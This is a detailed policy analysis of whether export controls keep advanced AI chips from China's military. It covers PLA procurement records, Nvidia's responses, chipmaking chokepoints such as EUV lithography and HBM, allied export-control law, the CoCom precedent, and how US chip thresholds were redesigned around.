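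The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan is also on the Entity List. In June 2026 it awarded a contract for RTX 5090 cards and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The order cost 148,500 yuan, about $22,000, so it can't have contained more than a few machines. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark openly in China and makes special versions of the RTX 5090 for Chinese customers. The notice does not specify which version the centre ordered. Either version would need a licence because the centre is listed, so the case is a fair example of how little the Entity List restrains a local reseller, though it provides almost no evidence about weapons.

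### Does the PLA need Nvidia?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. After the WireScreen study appeared, a company spokesperson called it "silly" to think that the Chinese military would rely on dozens of used GPUs, according to Washinmura's *US investigation* (2026), and said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications. Nvidia also told The New York Times that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Huang testified to Congress on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. That could well be true even if the PLA has Nvidia's chips, because the suppliers that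 Reuters and Radio Free Asia identified are Chinese companies.

The small scale of known military purchases supports part of Nvidia's case. The chips that C4ADS counted cost $1.7 million, while Reuters found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Classified purchases do not appear in open tenders, so the military total may be much larger. Still, nothing in these studies suggests that the PLA is assembling the thousands of accelerators it would need to train its own large language model.

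The comparison with a hundred thousand chips is misleading because the PLA can start with a model that has already been trained, although the figure may be fair for training the largest models. The sixteen H100s that the laboratory requested in May 2025 would be enough for some tasks and far too few for others. The estimates below use the same two example models and the same assumptions about the H100's speed as the earlier comparison of training times.

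| Task | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|
| Train the target detector | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight language model on 100 million tokens | about 2 hours |
| Train the 100-billion-weight language model from scratch | about 30 years |

A hundred million tokens is roughly the text of several hundred books, which is plenty for adapting a model to a specialist field, and the laboratory may have planned something like this. Three or four H100s have enough memory to run both of the models it named, but fine-tuning every weight of the larger one takes about sixteen, by a common rule of thumb.

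A few dozen chips can be useful to an army, but they do not necessarily have to be American. Kumar's point about using more of the weaker chips applies here. If a domestic chip did a fifth of the work of an H100, the laboratory would need 80 of them, which the PLA could surely find. The smaller the PLA's requests are, the easier they would be to meet from domestic production, which makes small requests difficult for export controls to stop.

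The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, makes the strongest official claim that Chinese chips fall short. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China. The report found that Huawei's and Cambricon's AI chips still trail those of Nvidia and AMD, and that the resulting gap in computing power is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". This finding covers China as a whole, however, and the PLA would probably be the last buyer affected by the shortage.

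The commission may add little new evidence on the PLA itself. According to a Taiwanese news account, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), it describes requests from 2019 to 2025 for Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for use in cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. The dates match WireScreen's exactly and the chips largely overlap, so the commission probably drew on the same records.

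The commission also says that China has yet to match CUDA, the Nvidia software that many developers use to write AI programs. This plausibly explains many of the small requests. A laboratory that downloads a popular model can usually run it on Nvidia chips straight away, but may have to adapt and debug the code before it runs well on another make. In that case, withholding Nvidia chips causes a real but small delay of some weeks or months.

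Many PLA tenders require domestic technology, as McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge, and this supports Huang's point about security. An army has good reason to worry about hidden weaknesses in a rival's hardware. But Costello found that sellers often hid American accelerators inside servers they described as domestic, so a requirement for Chinese equipment does not guarantee a Chinese chip. In the Jinan order, for example, the notice lists the Nvidia products under "Yixin", the reseller's own brand. The security worry is also stronger for some uses than others. Few engineers would choose a foreign chip for a missile's guidance system if they had a decent alternative, but they could simulate the missile's airflow on an Nvidia server that never connects to the internet.

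Nvidia is therefore probably right that the PLA could do without American chips for most of its direct uses. If Nvidia means that the PLA does not want them, its case is much weaker, because military units have requested them by name for years despite the controls and Beijing's push for self-sufficiency.

### Models trained on American chips

Nvidia's answers all concern chips that the army itself has, and do not address the other route, the PLA's use of civilian models. CSET's tenders include several requests for such models. In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a system based on a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. A few months earlier, a unit in Anhui province had requested a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and other large models and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another request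 was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The example closest to an AI weapon is also only a request, for a command and control system, again using DeepSeek, for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. The language model would more likely be used to turn an officer's instructions into tasks for the group and report back in plain language than to steer each vehicle, which it would do slowly and unreliably.

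The PLA's ability to download published models matters more for policy because one model can serve every unit and there is no military sale to forbid. This is part of the case for restricting chip exports to the whole country. The licensing policy of January 2026 does not close this gap. It allows H200s into China on condition that safeguards stop military users and blacklisted organisations from getting remote access to them, but a Chinese company could comply fully and still publish a better model for the PLA to download.

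How much the PLA gains this way is much harder to measure. A unit that downloads a free model and sets it up itself does not need to publish a tender. Even when a tender names a model, the name may be a poor guide to the chips used to train it. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the laboratory's request is almost certainly DeepSeek's adaptation of Llama, which the American company Meta trained and released for anyone to download. Denying chips to DeepSeek would not have kept Llama from the PLA. Chinese developers have reportedly also trained models on the outputs of American ones, which makes the contribution of the chips even harder to determine.

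It is unclear how much worse the PLA's models would be if Chinese companies had fewer American chips, and whether the difference would matter. A year-old model might translate documents nearly as well as a new one, but a modest improvement could decide whether a cyberattack succeeds. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading AI companies will ultimately slow the PLA's adoption of advanced AI. That seems right, since these companies develop China's most capable models and the PLA is asking for them by name. But McFaul and Bresnick do not estimate how large the effect would be, and it could not be estimated from procurement notices.

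The connection to American hardware may also be weakening. McFaul and Bresnick report that Beijing has issued guidance to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more domestic chips. Another developer, Zhipu, reportedly trains its models on Huawei's chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a joint report on Chinese AI models to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. If the PLA takes its models from companies that train on Huawei hardware, withholding Nvidia's chips will affect the PLA only to the extent that Huawei cannot make enough good chips.

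## Which steps in chipmaking can be cut off, and by whom?

The number of good chips Huawei can make depends heavily on foreign machines, materials and memory. Its main AI accelerator in 2026 is the Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that a teardown of the previous model, the Ascend 910C, found processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. For the 950, Huawei has moved production of the processor to China's SMIC, and its stock of Korean memory is running out.

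Premise 3 in the argument for the controls, that the supplying countries can deny the chips, therefore depends on chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or countries can carry out that they can refuse it to everyone else. Following an Ascend chip from design to server shows which steps are chokepoints.

### From design to server

An accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors, which engineers arrange with electronic design automation (EDA) software that also checks the circuit before anyone pays to make it. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, are among the leaders. Their software is hard to copy because it has to capture the quirks of each factory's process, which developers learn by working with the factory for years. Even so, Huawei has shipped several phone processors while cut off from Western design tools, according to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), who took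 apart one of them, the Kirin 9030, in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* But the chip uses a single library of standard circuit blocks, whereas TSMC's customers can mix a compact library with a faster one, and Ahmad and Wagner attribute this partly to the limits of Chinese software. Western software is also easy to obtain despite restrictions. Students at Tsinghua University use Cadence and Synopsys programs through back channels or special licences, according to research cited by Lind and Mastanduno (2025) in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

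The design then goes to a factory, which builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine adds a thin film, a lithography machine prints a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine carves the pattern into the film. Inspection machines check the result. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. It also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon of Japan. The big suppliers of deposition, etching and inspection machines include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

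These machines are hard to copy because they must repeat movements and reactions to within a few atoms' width, thousands of times a day. Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and Naura have made more progress in etching and deposition than China has made in lithography. Epoch AI expects no advanced Chinese lithography machine until after 2030. Beijing now requires companies that build or expand chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese firms. But China still imports a great deal of chipmaking equipment, $50.4 billion worth in 2025, up from $34.7 billion in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Direct American exports to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025, though this excludes what American firms ship from plants in other countries.

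The machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers, or they gradually lose their precision. Withholding service is the only control that can affect a machine already in a Chinese factory. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap.

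Chemicals are a chokepoint that governments have hardly used. Japanese companies are strong in photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that must be extremely pure and suited to a particular factory's process. It spoils within months to about a year, so it is harder to stockpile than machines. Lind and Mastanduno report that Japan balked when Washington wanted to extend the controls to chemicals, a major Japanese export.

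TSMC leads in fabrication, followed by Samsung and Intel. China's best foundry, SMIC, makes the Ascend 950's processor on its N+3 process, which belongs to the 7-nanometre generation. (Nanometre labels are marketing names that no longer correspond to any dimension of the chip.) A foundry's skill consists largely of knowing how to combine hundreds of steps without ruining the wafer, and this knowledge is spreading inside China. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. Restrictions on SMIC alone will therefore matter less.

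Russia is much further behind. Its best-known chipmaker, Mikron, has produced 90-nanometre and older chips, which are good enough for bank cards, transport passes and many simple military electronics. Before 2022, TSMC made Russian designers' more advanced processors. Samsung makes the processor in Nvidia's Jetson Orin module on an 8-nanometre process, many generations beyond Mikron's, so Russia has no prospect of making such a module in the next few years.

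The last steps are packaging and assembly. An accelerator's package holds several pieces of silicon side by side on an interposer, a slab with thousands of tiny wires that link the processor to its memory. TSMC's version of this technique is the industry's model. China is stronger in packaging than in lithography, and the Chinese firm Tongfu Microelectronics has reportedly supplied Huawei with advanced packaging. But a single failed connection can waste all the good silicon in the package.

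Server assembly is not a chokepoint. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips and plans one with 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 much stronger chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, although Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well the biggest ones will work.

### Printing fine lines with coarse light

The distance from one line on a chip to the next is called the pitch. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

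pitch = 2 × *k* × wavelength ÷ aperture

where the aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on how well the factory runs the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. With a good *k* of 0.28, they can print a pitch of about 80 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an aperture of only 0.33 and a more relaxed *k* of 0.4, an EUV machine can print a pitch of about 33 nanometres.

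The finest wires that Ahmad and Wagner measured on the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, less than half of what DUV can print directly. To make them, SMIC prints lines at a wider pitch that DUV can print, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' two sides. It then dissolves the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film in place of each one, which halves the pitch. Repeating the process halves it again.

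| Part of the Kirin 9030 | Pitch (nanometres) | Method that fits the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 | Halved twice |
| Lowest layer of wiring | 32.5 | Halved twice |
| Next two layers | 38 and 40 | Halved once |
| Middle layers | 80–82 | Printed directly |

This method produces only long parallel lines. To turn them into a circuit, the factory has to cut them in the right places, which takes one or more further exposures in the lithography machine. Each exposure needs its own mask (the stencil that carries the pattern) and must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. The extra work takes machine time, so a factory needs more machines to produce the same number of wafers. Each added step can also spoil some chips. If 20 additional steps each spoil 1 per cent, 18 per cent are lost.

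Much of this extra work is deposition and etching, so a government that wants to make it harder also has to control deposition and etching machines. The American rules of December 2024 did so explicitly, according to CSIS.

Errors hurt large chips most. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

The table applies this to a phone processor and to the processor pieces in two Ascend chips. The defect rates are assumed because SMIC does not publish its own.

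| Piece of silicon | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 | 87% | 66% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 | 67% | 30% |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 | 51% | 14% |

Real accelerators do somewhat better, because designers include spare circuits and switch off the broken ones. But the pattern explains why Huawei made the 950's pieces so much smaller than the 910C's when it moved from TSMC to SMIC, and Epoch AI also thinks this was the likely reason. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre AI chips. That now looks too strong, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is making hundreds of thousands of 950s on N+3. A process that is uneconomic by TSMC's standards can still be worth running if the customer has no alternative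 and the government is willing to pay. According to older figures reported by Asia Times, SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for comparable chips, and its yields were perhaps 50 per cent at 7 nanometres and 30 to 40 per cent at 5.

The first row of the table may matter as much for weapons as the other rows. The Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes in volume, includes a small processor for running AI models. A drone's edge module needs a chip of roughly this class, so the lack of EUV does little to keep China from making such chips itself.

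The lack of EUV also limits how far SMIC can advance, though less than people once expected. SMIC's N+3 process fits slightly more transistors per square millimetre than TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could match TSMC's N5, but SMIC would have to halve the pitch twice on at least one more layer of wiring, which would take still more masks and leave less room for error. TSMC will also have advanced by then, and Epoch AI expects its best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

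### Why memory decides how many accelerators work

A language model has to read its weights from memory to produce each token of its answer, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions that have the same processor silicon but different memory. The 950DT uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can read 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR uses a cheaper type and can read 1.6. Reading 100 gigabytes of weights once takes 25 milliseconds on a 144-gigabyte 950DT and 62.5 on a 950PR, so a single user can get at most 40 tokens a second from the 950DT and 16 from the 950PR. Slow memory matters less when a chip serves many users with each pass through the weights. It also matters less when the model is reading a long question, which depends more on the processor than on memory, and Huawei sells the 950PR for that stage.

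High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory chips placed right beside the processor. Signals and power travel up the stack through tiny holes filled with metal. Machines for making these connections are the main bottleneck when a factory switches from ordinary memory to HBM, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. Stacking also compounds small failure rates. If each layer goes on correctly 98 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work, and 78 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the market together with the American company Micron. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

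Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips this year. It expects half to be 950PRs, which don't use HBM, 430,000 to be older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 80,000 to be 950DTs with smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 are expected to use Chinese HBM, which comes mostly from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker.

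By a rough calculation, a small production line could use up all of Huawei's Chinese HBM. A standard wafer holds about 140 pieces of silicon the size of those in the Ascend 950. At a poor yield of 30 per cent, around 43 of them work, enough for 21 accelerators at two pieces each. A line that handles 1,000 wafers a month, which is tiny for a modern factory, would therefore make about 250,000 accelerators a year, as many as that HBM can supply. Any processor silicon beyond that has to go into chips with slower memory or be stored until more HBM is available.

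Estimates of Chinese supply differ. SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C accelerators, according to The Decoder. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, but the agreement adds little support because Epoch AI built its model on SemiAnalysis's factory data. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates about 600,000 accelerators from 7 million "dies", assuming eight stacks per accelerator and a yield of 70 per cent. This calculation holds only if each die is a complete stack. If each is a single layer, the number of accelerators would be several times lower.

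The shortage will probably ease. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites reports that CXMT has begun making a newer type, HBM3E, on a small scale and plans to expand considerably in 2027. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT devotes more than three times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026, after which Huawei's weak processors limit it more than the supply of memory does. CXMT is not on the Entity List and can still buy some American chipmaking equipment, the Congressional Research Service notes, even though it is the company most likely to end the shortage.

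### Controlling the chip or the machine

A ban on finished chips takes effect quickly. A company that planned to install 10,000 accelerators next spring has to do without them. But each chip withheld deprives the buyer of only a few years of computing, since better ones soon replace it. Smugglers can also carry accelerators in small parcels, and someone who gets hold of a thousand of them has a useful machine and needs nothing more from the maker except perhaps software.

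Controls on machines take much longer to have an effect, because factories keep using the ones they already own. SMIC built its 7-nanometre business on DUV machines it had bought lawfully. But the controls eventually affect every chip the missing machines would have made. The small production line in the example above makes a quarter of a million accelerators a year for as long as it runs. Smuggling that many finished chips every year would be a huge operation.

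A lithography machine is also very hard to smuggle. An EUV machine weighs more than 100 tonnes, and ASML's own engineers install it. Other equipment is easier to divert, because most etching and deposition machines that work for 7-nanometre chips also work for older 28-nanometre chips. A Chinese buyer can say a machine is for the older chips and then use it to make advanced ones. People in the industry told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. Suppliers have also broken the rules. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for unlawfully sending SMIC 56 shipments, worth about half that amount, through its South Korean subsidiary.

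HBM falls in between. It is small enough to smuggle and easy to stockpile, so a control announced in December 2024 is only now starting to hurt. But a stack of HBM has little use outside an accelerator, and only a few companies in China can put it into one.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, would keep the controls on chipmaking machines and drop the broad bans on chips. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025) accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but objects to closing the whole Chinese market. It argues that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for the next generation of products, and that when Nvidia has to leave China, its customers go to Huawei, which then has both the money and the incentive to improve. ITIF supports controls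 on machines because China can't easily replace them and because a single restriction slows production of everything they would have made. It admits that toolmakers would lose sales and wants allied countries to build up other markets for them.

The case for controlling machines is sound, but ITIF's argument against controlling chips applies to machines as well. A Chinese factory that can't buy from Lam Research will buy from AMEC instead, and the rule on buying half of all equipment at home also sends business to Chinese toolmakers. The difference is that a competitor to ASML takes far longer to build than a competitor to Nvidia. ITIF also cited analysts who expected the 910C to match Nvidia's H100, but Epoch AI estimates that even the newer 950 has only about half the H100's computing power.

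Controls on chipmaking machines also depend on controls on chips, which ITIF doesn't address. If Chinese companies could buy as many Nvidia accelerators as they liked, the shortage of good Chinese ones would hardly hold back their AI models. A ban on chips alone would work only until Chinese factories had bought the equipment to make replacements. Beijing finances Nvidia's Chinese rivals, so they would still have funding even if, as ITIF might argue, customers who depend on Nvidia's products won't finance them.

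### What the allies can do under their own laws

No single country controls all the chokepoints. The United States is strong in design software and several kinds of factory equipment, but EUV machines are made in the Netherlands, most HBM is made in South Korea, and the best foundry is Taiwanese. The US government can claim authority over much of this foreign production through the foreign direct product rule, because nearly all of it uses American technology. Enforcing that claim against a Dutch or Japanese company is much easier when the company's own government agrees.

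Agreement is slow because most allies built their export control systems around international lists meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains the main list for technology with both civilian and military uses, requires consensus among its members, including Russia. Its founding document rules out targeting any one country, and adding an item can take up to three years. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that the allies can still restrict chips and equipment on their own, but with fewer legal tools than the United States has.

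The Netherlands relied on an article of the European Union's export regulation that lets member states add controls for public security reasons. The Dutch government allows no EUV exports to China and since September 2023 has required licences for the more advanced DUV machines. ASML also needs a licence to service, update or supply parts for some of the machines it has already sold. Licences can still be granted, and older DUV models don't need one. The Netherlands has no equivalent of the Entity List. To restrict a particular Chinese company, European governments have to use sanctions law instead.

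In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 trade law. Officials do not presume that applications should be denied, and Japan's list of suspect foreign organisations covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The United States also restricts what its citizens may do to help Chinese chip factories, but neither Japan nor the Netherlands does.

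South Korea could restrict exports too, but it has passed no chip controls aimed at China. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, and the chairman of SK Hynix has said that if the company gave up the Chinese market, "we won't be able to recover". South Korea does use a law against leaking industrial technology to stop some transfers, but otherwise it leaves the matter to American rules. CSIS suggests this may suit South Korea because it gives China less reason to blame it.

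Of the four, only Taiwan has anything like controls on advanced chips that apply to all of China. Other laws limit how far Taiwanese people and companies may help the Chinese chip industry. But TSMC has made advanced chips for Chinese firms that are not blacklisted, such as Alibaba, and Huawei used other design companies as a front to get TSMC to make its Ascend chips.

Looser rules matter because companies take advantage of them. When Japan required licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, and Japan couldn't stop them without a foreign direct product rule. Delays in enforcement also matter. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but enforcement began four months later in Japan and six months later in the Netherlands. In June and July 2023, China imported $5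 billion worth of chipmaking equipment, mostly from those two countries, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

### CoCom

The United States has tried to hold such a coalition together before. From 1949 to 1994, it worked with most of its NATO allies and Japan to ban sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. They coordinated the ban through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that kept common lists of forbidden goods. After examining CoCom's record, Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic about the controls on China.

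CoCom's members agreed most easily when the lists of controlled goods were short. The United States kept trying to add to them, partly to punish the Soviet Union for actions such as the invasion of Afghanistan, and by the 1980s the Pentagon was insisting on controls on ordinary personal computers. Members also asked for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. In the worst known leak, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down before, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling them similar equipment.

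It is difficult to say how long CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated, from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Both estimates come from the department that most wanted strict controls, so they should be treated with some caution, but they suggest that controls caused a delay of years and that leaks could greatly shorten it.

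Lind and Mastanduno think conditions for allied export controls are worse now than they were under CoCom. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly and never accounted for more than about a tenth of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, and the Dutch have little reason to fear its army. CoCom's decisions also applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time, which gives China months to stockpile.

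Their pessimism seems right for etching and deposition machines, where suppliers in several countries compete and can lose business to one another, as Toshiba feared it would. It is less convincing for EUV machines, because no other company can fill an order that ASML refuses. The Dutch government can therefore cut off the supply of EUV machines on its own, as long as it remains willing.

After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration put CoCom under its greatest strain by extending US sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry out their contracts anyway.

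A similar quarrel is now under way over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress aimed mainly at ASML, Nikon and Canon (CSIS, *New Momentum, Old Problems*). The bill would require American officials to ask the allies for country-wide equipment controls and a policy of refusing to sell to certain Chinese factories or service equipment inside them (US House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). Allies that decline could face American sanctions. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over the company unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML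 sales*, 2026).

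## What do the rules on China forbid?

American rules require a licence for nearly all sales of AI accelerators to buyers in China and to Chinese companies elsewhere, but they do not ban these sales outright. They also set out how officials should treat each kind of licence application. Since 19 November 2026, they have also required a licence for chips that a foreign data centre will use to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. How a sale is treated depends largely on the chip, its route, and who owns and uses the data centre, so similar sales can be treated very differently.

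| Transaction | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An exporter ships H200s from the United States to a civilian company in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions |
| An exporter ships the same chips to China directly from Taiwan | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| An exporter ships B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, to China | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
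| A Chinese company buys H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| A Japanese company buys H200s for a data centre in Japan and will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| The same Japanese company will rent out only 500 to Chinese customers | No licence needed |
| A European company buys H200s for a data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | Licence needed |
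| An American company does the same | No licence needed if the seller reports the sale |

An edge module such as the Jetson is far too weak for these limits to apply. A Chinese robot maker can usually buy one freely, unless the company is on the Entity List or the seller knows of a forbidden use.

### Why the measure keeps changing

BIS has rewritten its definition of a controlled chip several times, largely because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell outside it. In October 2022, the controls covered a chip if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, left the processor unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It turned the H100 into the H800 in much the same way. Slow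 links hold up training because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but programmers can arrange the work so that the chips wait less, as DeepSeek's engineers did with H800s.

The rules that took effect on 17 November 2023 dropped link speed from the test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS presented them as closing loopholes in the previous year's rules. BIS also added a second measure:

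performance density = TPP ÷ area of silicon in square millimetres

Without the density threshold, a company could have divided a large accelerator into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sold them together. An H100 has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958 but the same density. The 2023 rules would still cover it, because they apply to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

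Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell below these limits. It has as much silicon as an H100, but Nvidia cut its computing power to 15 per cent of the H100's. Its density is therefore about 2.9, below 3.2. For chips of that density the rules set a TPP limit of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368. With 2 per cent more computing power, the H20 would have been controlled.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
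|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Controlled since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free until 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Controlled; case-by-case review possible since January 2026 |

The 2023 rules held back the training of large models much more than their use. They no longer counted link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second. The rules had never counted memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. For a single user, reading 70 gigabytes of weights to produce one token takes 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20, even though the H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power. For training, matching the computing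 power of 2,000 H100s would take about 13,400 H20s.

BIS had begun to restrict memory by then, but at first only as a separate component. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced controls on HBM and chipmaking tools, including new foreign direct product rules for some tools made outside the United States. It also clarified the controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program or machine. A factory that cannot renew its keys may be unable to use equipment it already owns. The rule did not affect the H20, because Nvidia sold it as a finished chip with the memory already in the package.

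In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July, the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. The published thresholds stayed the same throughout, so anyone who checked the H20's TPP against them would have concluded that Nvidia needed no licence.

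A rule that limits only one number leaves room for this kind of design. Link speed, processing power and memory speed each limit a different part of the work, so a designer can cut the one that the rules measure and keep the others. Each redesign had drawbacks for Nvidia. The H20, for example, was expensive for what it did, because Nvidia had to use a full-sized piece of silicon and give up most of its computing power. But Chinese companies still found the chips good enough to buy in large numbers, and each correction to the rules came about a year or more after the last one.

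### The H200 policy

The government adjusted the threshold to fit the H200. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and AMD sell its similar MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule that put this into effect on 15 January 2026 allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000. The B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, is well above both limits.

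The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions make it hard to design a special chip for this route. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must explain any change to its specifications since launch. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of the total its maker has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The limit would be zero for a chip sold only in China, as Nvidia's H20 was.

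An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before shipment. This should catch chips that are faster than declared, but it gives no protection once the chips are in China. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that the chips are not for military users or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The exporter must also give BIS a list of any customers from China, Russia and six other places who will use the chips remotely, and describe how the buyer will keep forbidden users out.

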